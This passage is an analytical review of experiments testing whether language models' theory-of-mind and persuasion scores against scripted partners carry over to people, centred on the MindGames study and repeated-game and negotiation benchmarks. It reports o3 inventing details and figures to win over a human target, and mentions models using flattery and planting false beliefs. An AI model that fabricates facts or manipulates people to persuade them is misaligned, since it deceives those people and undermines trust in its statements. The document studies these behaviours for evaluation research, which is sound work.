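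Later experiments suggest that the low starting point was partly due to the games. Ben Meijering and colleagues (2011) presented similar choices as marbles rolling past trapdoors and trained people step by step. They found that this kind of reasoning was not so difficult. In *Levels of Theory-of-Mind Reasoning in Competitive Games* (2012), Adam Goodie, Prashant Doshi and Diana Young used simpler games in which one player's gain was the other's loss. People tended to expect a far-sighted opponent from the start. Many kept expecting one even when they played against a short-sighted program, and made worse choices as a result.

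In that last case, subjects lost points by assuming the program had more foresight than it did. Their scores show that they had the wrong idea of this opponent, or were slow to revise it, not that they were unable to reason about what someone else expects. Since a fixed policy rewards only the depth of reasoning that works against it, experimenters need to use opponents with different depths of reasoning and look at subjects' predictions as well as their scores.

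### Why o3 might have failed

o3 won only 6% of hidden games in MindGames, which Moore and colleagues took as a sign that it lacks a causal understanding of other minds. They also listed other possible reasons: weak planning over several steps, poor memory or poor tracking of who knows what, a partner that doesn't cooperate as people do, and mistakes by GPT-4o in reading the messages. The available evidence is stronger against some of these explanations than others.

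GPT-4o's mistakes are the easiest to assess. Suppose it missed each necessary fact as often as it missed disclosures in the audit, 8 times in 34, and independently. A persuader who stated both facts once would then get both registered with probability

(26/34)² = 0.58.

Errors on this scale could lower a true success rate of 10% to 6%, but a true rate of 29%, the human rate, would fall only to 17%. The errors also affected human persuaders, and they would sometimes have helped o3 when the classifier failed to register a harmful fact. GPT-4o also missed 3 of the 17 messages that contained a question, but o3 read the replies and could ask again. o3 won 65% of revealed games with the same classifier, so misread messages can account for only a small part of the difference.

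Poor tracking probably contributed. Late in the failed game about language models, o3 told the target that there was an effect "you haven't seen yet", without having asked what the target knew about it. Two messages later it wrote "You now dislike all three axes", as if the target had changed its mind, though the target's values had stayed the same throughout. But poor tracking can't be the whole explanation, because o1-preview disclosed facts freely in its first message, before there was anything to track. o3 also handled a long list of facts well in the revealed condition, where the screen showed what the target knew.

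Weak planning is harder to rule out. A revealed game needs only one good message, so o3's success there shows that it can calculate which facts to disclose, not that it can plan a conversation. In their 2025 paper, Moore and colleagues tried several changes to the hidden condition that bear on this. They gave o1-preview 20 games with each:

| Change to the hidden condition | o1-preview's success |
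|---|---|
| None | 20% |
| A hint to ask about the target's preferences | No improvement |
| A complete successful game as an example | 60% |
| A forced choice each turn between asking and disclosing | 80% |

These figures are rough because they come from only 20 games. The last could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 92%, and the one above it from 39% to 78%. Both are still clearly higher than 20%, and the forced choice brought o1-preview's score close to its 78% in the revealed condition.

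Under the forced choice, the model still had to decide when to ask, use the answers, choose the right facts and stop in time. It could evidently do this in most games. In the ordinary version, it seems to have lacked the tendency to gather information before making its case. The forced-choice format may have helped by preventing it from opening with a sales pitch that contained a question or two. The format also presented asking as an option at every turn, which spared the model some of the planning.

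The hint led o1-preview to ask about everything the target knew and valued in more games, but o1-preview did not win more often. Asking is not enough if the model has already revealed too much or doesn't use the answers well. Models that do not reason at length before answering also asked more questions in all the variants, in some cases in every game, but did not win more often either. They seem to have struggled with the calculation. DeepSeek-R1 improved only with the forced choice.

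None of these variants used o3, but it is a reasonable guess that o3 would have improved in the same way, since both models did far better in revealed games than in hidden ones. Moore and colleagues can fairly reply that people received the same instructions as the models, without an example or a menu, and did better. That is evidence about what people and models do without guidance, but only weak evidence that the models lack the ability, because a modest change in format removed most of the failure. The experimenters did not try the variants with people, who might also have improved.

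The program's lack of cooperation could have hurt o3 more than it hurt people. The program volunteers nothing, contrary to Grice's principle, and Moore and colleagues suggest that language models may rely on partners who volunteer information, because most of the conversation they learn from is cooperative. Human persuaders faced the same problem and responded by asking more than six questions a game. The task was therefore still possible, but o3 may have lacked cues that it normally uses. o3 persuaded human targets far more often, but people differ from the program in many other ways, so this comparison cannot show whether the lack of cooperation was the cause. A better test would add one line of code that makes the program state its values in its first reply, and change nothing else. If o3 then won most of its hidden games, this would suggest that it had trouble getting information from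 an unhelpful partner, not using it.

### The case for artificial tests

Moore and colleagues compare their task with the Stroop test to answer an objection many people would raise, that nobody in ordinary life talks to anything like the MindGames target. In the Stroop test, people see the word "red" printed in blue and have to name the colour of the ink. They take longer than when the word and the ink match, because they cannot easily stop themselves from reading. Hardly anyone has to name the ink colours of misleading words outside a laboratory, but psychologists have learned a good deal about attention and reading from the test.

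The psychologist Douglas Mook's 1983 paper *In Defense of External Invalidity* makes the general argument that many experiments are meant to test what a theory says should happen in the laboratory, or to show that something can happen at all, rather than to predict behaviour outside it. In one of his examples, Harry Harlow gave infant monkeys a choice between a wire "mother" that gave milk and a cloth one that did not, and they clung to the cloth one. Wild monkeys have no such artificial mothers, but the result was evidence against the theory that infants become attached to whoever feeds them.

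This defence works well for some conclusions from scripted partners. Moore and colleagues can say that some adults are able to discover what a stranger knows and values and use it to change the stranger's choice, because the program leaves so few other ways to win. Riemer and colleagues can say that a model may predict its partner and fail to act on the prediction, because Mixtral did so. One clear case is enough to refute the assumption that the two abilities always go together, even if no real opponent plays rock 100 times in a row.

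To support a claim about a mechanism, a test needs conditions that differ in little else. The Stroop test is convincing because its two conditions differ in very little apart from whether the word matches the ink colour. The hidden and revealed conditions of MindGames differ in whether the persuader has to ask questions, remember the answers, judge when it knows enough and plan over several messages. o3's lower score in the hidden condition could come from any of these differences. Mook's defence of artificial tasks does not solve this problem.

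This defence also does not cover claims about absence or frequency. An experimenter can show that a model lacks an ability only if the model fails under conditions that give the ability a fair chance to appear. The 80% that o1-preview scored with the forced choice suggests that the standard game does not provide those conditions. The game also cannot show how often people reason in this way when they don't have to, and Moore and colleagues conclude that people seldom rely on such reasoning in more natural persuasion. Anyone who uses o3's 6% to estimate how often it would persuade a customer or a voter is making a prediction about people, which is the kind of claim Mook said such experiments need not support.

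## Do results with a scripted partner carry over to people?

Moore and colleagues tested that kind of prediction by having people play the program's part in MindGames. Human persuaders had won 29% of hidden games against the program, and o3 had won 6%. If these scores carried over to human targets, o3 would seldom persuade anyone whose views it had to find out, and an ordinary person would do much better. This test is the most direct evidence on the question because the target changed while the rules and topics stayed almost the same.

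### The same game with human targets

Experiment 2 had 152 participants, some as persuaders and some as targets. Each target received assigned values and the same partial information the program would have had. Targets made a first choice before reading any messages, talked with a human persuader or with o3, and then chose again. In Experiment 3, which had 79 participants, targets kept their own values. A survey beforehand asked whether they wanted each attribute to increase, decrease or stay the same, and the game showed them their answers as they played. A persuader could also win by changing what the target cared about.

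| Target | Persuader | Hidden | Revealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program | People | 29% | 22% |
| Program | o3 | 6% | 65% |
| People with assigned values | People | 34% | 35% |
| People with assigned values | o3 | 51% | 66% |
| People with their own values | People | 37% | 54% |
| People with their own values | o3 | 43% | 94% |

In the hidden condition, o3 scored higher than human persuaders in both experiments with human targets, but neither difference was significant. In the revealed condition, o3's lead was significant in both experiments before correcting for testing several hypotheses (p = 0.005 and p = 0.013). After the correction, the lead was still significant when targets had assigned values but just missed the usual threshold when they had their own (p = 0.051). Seeing the target's values made no significant difference to human persuaders in either experiment, and it helped o3 significantly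 only when targets had their own values.

These results show that the human lead disappeared, but not that o3 persuades people better than humans do when it has to find out what people think. According to the published estimates, o3's performance relative to human persuaders improved by more than four standard errors between Experiments 1 and 2. Chance is unlikely to explain the change, although the two experiments recruited different people at different times.

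### What the program would have done with the same conversations

In the revealed condition, o3 won about as often against people with assigned values (66% of games) as against the program (65%), but a further analysis suggests that it won the two sets of games in different ways.

Moore and colleagues took each conversation with a human target and used GPT-4o and the program's decision rule to work out what the program would have chosen after the same messages. These are the results for Experiment 2:

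| Persuader | Condition | Persuaded the person | Would have persuaded the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Hidden | 34% | 2% |
| People | Revealed | 35% | 0% |
| o3 | Hidden | 51% | 2% |
| o3 | Revealed | 66% | 17% |

Each 2% represents one game. The gap was wider in Experiment 3. Human persuaders won 45% of all games but would have won 4% against the program, and o3 won 66% but would have won 12% against it.

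This replay shows how much the target's way of choosing mattered when the persuader's words stayed the same. It does not show how well the same persuaders would have played against the program, because they would have seen its replies and could have changed their approach. The human persuaders in Experiment 1 presumably did so when they won 29% of hidden games.

GPT-4o's mistakes could have made the gap look a little wider than it is. If it missed necessary facts as often as it missed disclosures in the audit, the true figure would be between 3% and 4% rather than 2%, which is still far below 34% or 51%.

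### Why people were easier to persuade

Part of the gap arises because the program always kept its earlier choice in a tie, which people did not have to do. In Experiment 2, people chose what the program would have chosen in 61% of games. In another 20%, they made a different choice that was equally good given the information they had. In the remaining 19%, their choice was better for them than the program's. The program's choice was almost never better than theirs.

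The published percentages allow a rough estimate of how much the tie rule matters. Persuaders won about 82 of the 184 games in the main analysis and would have won about 8 against the program. The difference of 74 games is 40%, almost exactly the share in which the person and the program chose differently. So in nearly all of these disagreements, the person seems to have accepted a proposal that the program would have refused. About half of the disagreements were ties. Moore and colleagues could check the estimate without recruiting more participants, by rescoring the same conversations with a program that breaks ties in the persuader's favour.

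From the comparison of choices, Moore and colleagues conclude that human error does not explain why people were easier for o3 to persuade, since people hardly ever ended up with a worse proposal than the program would have chosen. This does rule out the idea that o3 talked people into choices that hurt them, judged by their assigned values.

But it doesn't show that the targets reasoned well. In the worked example, the target starts with proposal C, which is the worst of the three once all the facts are known, so any change of mind is an improvement, even if the target only wanted to be agreeable. In games built like this, a careful target and a gullible one can both be better off than the program. Moore and colleagues acknowledge elsewhere in the paper that persuaders may have exploited errors in reasoning.

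People also volunteer information. For example, someone who asks which proposal is best for the environment reveals that they care about the environment. In hidden games, human persuaders asked 1.6 questions about the target's knowledge and values in Experiment 2, down from 6.1 with the program, and o3 asked 0.4, down from 4.7. Targets still revealed about as much information as before. Volunteered information probably helped o3 more than it helped human persuaders, because drawing out information had been o3's main weakness against the program.

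Volunteered information can't explain the replay results, though. Persuaders who knew what the target valued could have chosen facts that would also have convinced the program, but hardly any did. They must have relied partly on things the program ignores.

One of these is invented detail. In an Experiment 3 game about ocean energy, a human target asked o3 how its proposal would strengthen marine ecosystems. o3 described floating devices with light moorings and said that 2% of project revenue would pay for restoring kelp and coral. It later gave figures for the risk to fish and birds. None of this was in the facts of the game. o3 had made it up, and the target had no way of knowing that. The target asked several more questions and then chose o3's proposal.

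Moore and colleagues also suggest that o3 succeeded by giving people a lot of information. In the hidden games of Experiment 2, o3 averaged 254 characters per message and disclosed 4.4 facts per game, compared with 89 characters and 1.9 facts for human persuaders. But their statistical checks do not support a simple effect of quantity. When they controlled for message length and the number of facts, longer messages were associated with less success in Experiment 2, the number of facts made no clear difference, and o3's estimated advantage grew. This is hard to interpret because o3 wrote most of the long messages and a persuader who meets resistance may write more. Still, it suggests that the content of o3's messages mattered more than their length.

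The instructions may have helped every persuader. Human targets in Experiment 2 saw an on-screen instruction to "listen to the other player to help make your choice". Most people don't approach an advertisement or a political message that way. Some targets were also very agreeable. In one Experiment 3 game, the target answered nearly everything a human persuader wrote with a few words of agreement.

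### How strong the evidence is

Moore and colleagues planned to collect 200 games per condition but reduced this to 100, before looking at the data, because too many participants were dropping out. They excluded unfinished games and games with mismatched first choices. This left 184 of 413 games in Experiment 2, where 182 had mismatched first choices, and 146 of 422 in Experiment 3, where 224 did. The remaining games were divided among four combinations of persuader and condition.

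There is a good reason for the exclusions. A target whose first choice does not fit its values may have started with the persuader's own proposal, and the persuader would then get credit for a win without persuading anyone. But the rule strongly affects the results. Moore and colleagues also published estimates with these games put back in, which imply roughly the following success rates for Experiment 3:

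| Persuader and condition | Mismatched games left out | Mismatched games included |
|---|---|---|
| People, hidden | 37% | 56% |
| People, revealed | 54% | 57% |
| o3, hidden | 43% | 75% |
| o3, revealed | 94% | 85% |

With all these games included, o3's lead over people in the hidden condition becomes significant, even after correction for multiple tests. The difference between its own hidden and revealed scores is no longer significant. The contrast between 43% and 94% therefore depends on which games are counted, and it does not show that o3 still needs to be shown what a real person values. Removing only the games in which the target started with the persuader's proposal would keep more of the data and still avoid crediting persuaders for choices the target had already made.

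The exclusions were also uneven. In Experiment 3, the rule removed about half of the games with human persuaders and three quarters of those with o3. o3 can't have caused this, because targets made their first choice before it wrote anything. The two groups of targets must have differed from the start, which can easily happen when 79 people are divided among three roles. Some mismatches may also have come from the software. If someone was neutral about most attributes, the software could fail to find a game that fitted their values and would give them one that didn't.

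The 94% figure comes from only 18 games, of which o3 won 17. Even if the games had been independent, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 74% to 99%, and they were not fully independent because each target could play up to five.

Another weakness is the chance baseline. Moore and colleagues tested whether persuaders won more than 7.5% of games, the rate they had calculated for someone disclosing random facts to the program. That figure has little meaning for human targets, who can change their minds for other reasons. If targets had picked one of the three proposals at random at the end, persuaders would have won a third of the games, and human persuaders won 34% and 37% of hidden games. To measure the conversations' effect, the experimenters would need a group of targets who chose twice without talking to anyone.

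Experiments 2 and 3 also tested only one AI model, o3. But its success with people fits work cited by Moore and colleagues, in which Salvi and colleagues (2024) and Schoenegger and colleagues (2025) found language models more persuasive than human persuaders. The safest conclusion from MindGames is that failure against the scripted partner did not predict failure with people. The exact success rates are much less certain.

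A different group of people might have behaved more like the program. Moore and colleagues cite a theory by the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo, in which people sometimes weigh a message carefully and sometimes respond to superficial cues. Moore and colleagues predict that human persuaders may outperform o3 with targets who think carefully, because tailored arguments should matter more to those targets. An experimenter could test this by paying some targets much more for a good choice. The same persuaders could also play against both the program and people, to test whether those who do well with one also do well with the other.

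### Repeated games with programs and with people

Some results have carried over better. In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) used scripted partners to find a weakness in GPT-4, corrected it, and then checked whether the correction also helped when GPT-4 played with people.

One of their games is called Battle of the Sexes. Two players each choose between two options and earn nothing unless they choose the same one. If they match, the player who prefers that option earns 10 points and the other earns 7. People who play this game repeatedly often learn to take turns, so Akata and colleagues wrote a program that alternated between the options. GPT-4 kept choosing its own favourite and matched the program in only half of the rounds. Over ten rounds this earns 50 points, while alternating with the program would earn

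5 × 10 + 5 × 7 = 85.

When Akata and colleagues asked GPT-4 to predict the program's next move, it was right from the fifth round onwards but, like the models that predicted rock and failed to play paper, it did not act on its predictions. When they told it to predict the other player's move before choosing its own, it began to alternate in the fifth round.

Akata and colleagues then had 195 people play ten rounds with either the ordinary GPT-4 or the version that predicted the other player's move first. People and GPT-4 matched more often with the second version, and people earned significantly more. In the prisoner's dilemma, the prediction step slightly increased mutual cooperation but did not change people's scores. The scripted partner had therefore revealed a real weakness in GPT-4, and the remedy worked with people in the game where that weakness mattered. An improvement like this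 carries over more easily than a score, because people only have to respond to the change in the same direction as the program did. The program's alternation was also something people were already known to do.

The same paper describes a scripted partner that could give a misleading result. In the paper's version of the prisoner's dilemma, each player earns 8 points a round if both cooperate and 5 if both defect, while a player who defects against a cooperator earns 10. The scripted partner defected in the first round and then cooperated for the rest of the game, whatever GPT-4 did. After that first defection, GPT-4 defected in every round and earned 10 points each time, which is the best possible play against this partner. But a person would probably stop cooperating too, and both players would then earn 5 points a round instead of 8. Playing perfectly against a partner that never retaliates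 is therefore weak evidence of how well a player gets on with people who do.

*Cooperating with machines* (Crandall, Oudah and colleagues, 2018) compared 25 algorithms in a wide range of two-player games, using six measures of success and three lengths of game. A learning algorithm called S++ came first or second on every measure at every length. It quickly learned to cooperate with copies of itself and to exploit weaker opponents. But when people played four repeated games with it, both sides cooperated in fewer than 30% of rounds.

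People paired with each other also failed to cooperate consistently, so this result doesn't necessarily mean that S++ was bad at dealing with people. In a later experiment with 66 volunteers and three games, Crandall and colleagues let players send each other short messages from a fixed list, and gave the algorithm a way to write and respond to them. Mutual cooperation doubled, both between people and between people and the algorithm. The original tournament could not have shown how much messages matter to people, because none of the algorithms could send any.

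People also change their approach during a game, and a test with unchanging partners can miss how quickly a model adjusts. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) reports that language models did at least as well as the best of 240 classical strategies in repeated prisoner's dilemmas. When the experimenters replaced one strategy with another partway through a game, however, people adjusted about 24 rounds sooner than the models did.

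### Programs that stand in for people

The MindGames program follows a single author's idea of how a target should behave. Lin, Kraus and colleagues (2010), in *Facilitating the Evaluation of Automated Negotiators Using Peer Designed Agents*, tried to represent people better by asking students to write programs that negotiated as the students saw fit. They used about 50 of these programs and more than 300 human negotiators to evaluate three automated negotiators built by researchers.

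The negotiations concerned a job contract, a tobacco treaty between England and Zimbabwe, and the exchange of chips in Colored Trails. For each role, Lin and colleagues tested whether the automated negotiator scored higher with the student programs than those programs did with each other, and then ran the same comparison with people. The two results matched in 10 of 11 comparisons.

This agreement is encouraging but less impressive than it looks. The automated negotiators came out ahead in 10 of the 11 comparisons with programs and in 9 of the 11 with people. Even if the two sets of results were unrelated, about eight of the answers would match, simply because the negotiators nearly always came out ahead. The one exception also matters in practice. These are the average scores in the employer's role:

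| Employer | Negotiating with student programs | Negotiating with people |
|---|---|---|
| KBAgent | 438 | 473 |
| QOAgent | 466 | 417 |
| Student programs or people, among themselves | 368 | 424 |

As the employer, QOAgent did better than KBAgent in tests with the programs, but KBAgent did better with people. The size of an advantage carried over even less well. As England in the treaty negotiation, QOAgent was ahead by 412 points with the programs and by 71 with people. Lin and colleagues claim only that results with the programs can be used to predict whether a negotiator will do better, not by how much, and they recommend testing with programs before people.

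How well programs predict the human ranking also depends on which programs the experimenter uses. *ZSC-Eval* (2023) compares five ways of training AI agents to play Overcooked with unfamiliar partners. When the partners were agents that had learned by playing with copies of themselves, the resulting ranking had a correlation with the human ranking of 0.70 in one kitchen and 0.10 in another. With only five methods to rank, two unrelated orders would reach 0.70 or more about 12% of the time, so even the higher figure is weak evidence that the rankings agree. Partners generated to behave in more varied ways produced the rankings closest to the human ones.

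Researchers are still trying to build better substitutes for human partners. *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026) describes programmed partners with limits on perception and movement based on human physiology. They behave somewhat like real players but vary less, and no study with people has yet shown whether the rankings they produce hold with human partners. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) tests agents with other AI agents, with models trained to imitate people, and with people, so its results don't depend on any one substitute. The human players also reported how smoothly the cooperation went, which an agent's score may not show.

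### Errors in both directions

A low score against a naive-rational partner provides almost no reassurance to a safety team that wants to know whether a new model could persuade strangers to change their minds. In the hidden version of MindGames, o3 scored 6% against such a partner, but it persuaded about half of the people in the role-playing version. The scripted partner is immune to flattery, made-up figures and reframed values, so it can't measure the danger from a model that uses them.

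The opposite mistake is more likely when a developer wants a model to work well with people. In *LLM Agents for Bargaining with Utility-based Feedback* (2025), a small OpenAI model acted as the buyer and a Google model as the seller. The buyer offered $350, the seller refused and asked for $375, and the buyer then lowered its offer. The seller eventually agreed to a deal. A human seller would more likely have taken offence or stopped negotiating, so the buyer's success probably reflects this seller's behaviour more than the buyer's skill. The seller was a language model with no fixed policy, but a scripted seller that accepts any profitable price would reward the same tactic.

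Final results can hide this problem even when people take part. In *PieArena* (2026), students negotiating with language-model agents reached a deal in 92% of 89 sessions of one exercise and 93% of 55 sessions of another. When almost everyone reaches a deal, the deal rate does little to separate good negotiators from bad ones. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) compares people, language models and programs that calculate the best offer from estimates about the other players. The programs gained the most from trading but often had their offers rejected, while people seemed to follow unwritten rules of fairness. The programs' approach looks best in a single game, but frequent rejections could hurt anyone who has to deal with the same people again.

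The same caution applies to GPT-5's high score in the belief-planting test by Slater and colleagues. The characters in that test only watch and go where the player sends them, so a model can reliably get one out of the room before moving something. A real colleague might ask why, refuse, or come back early.
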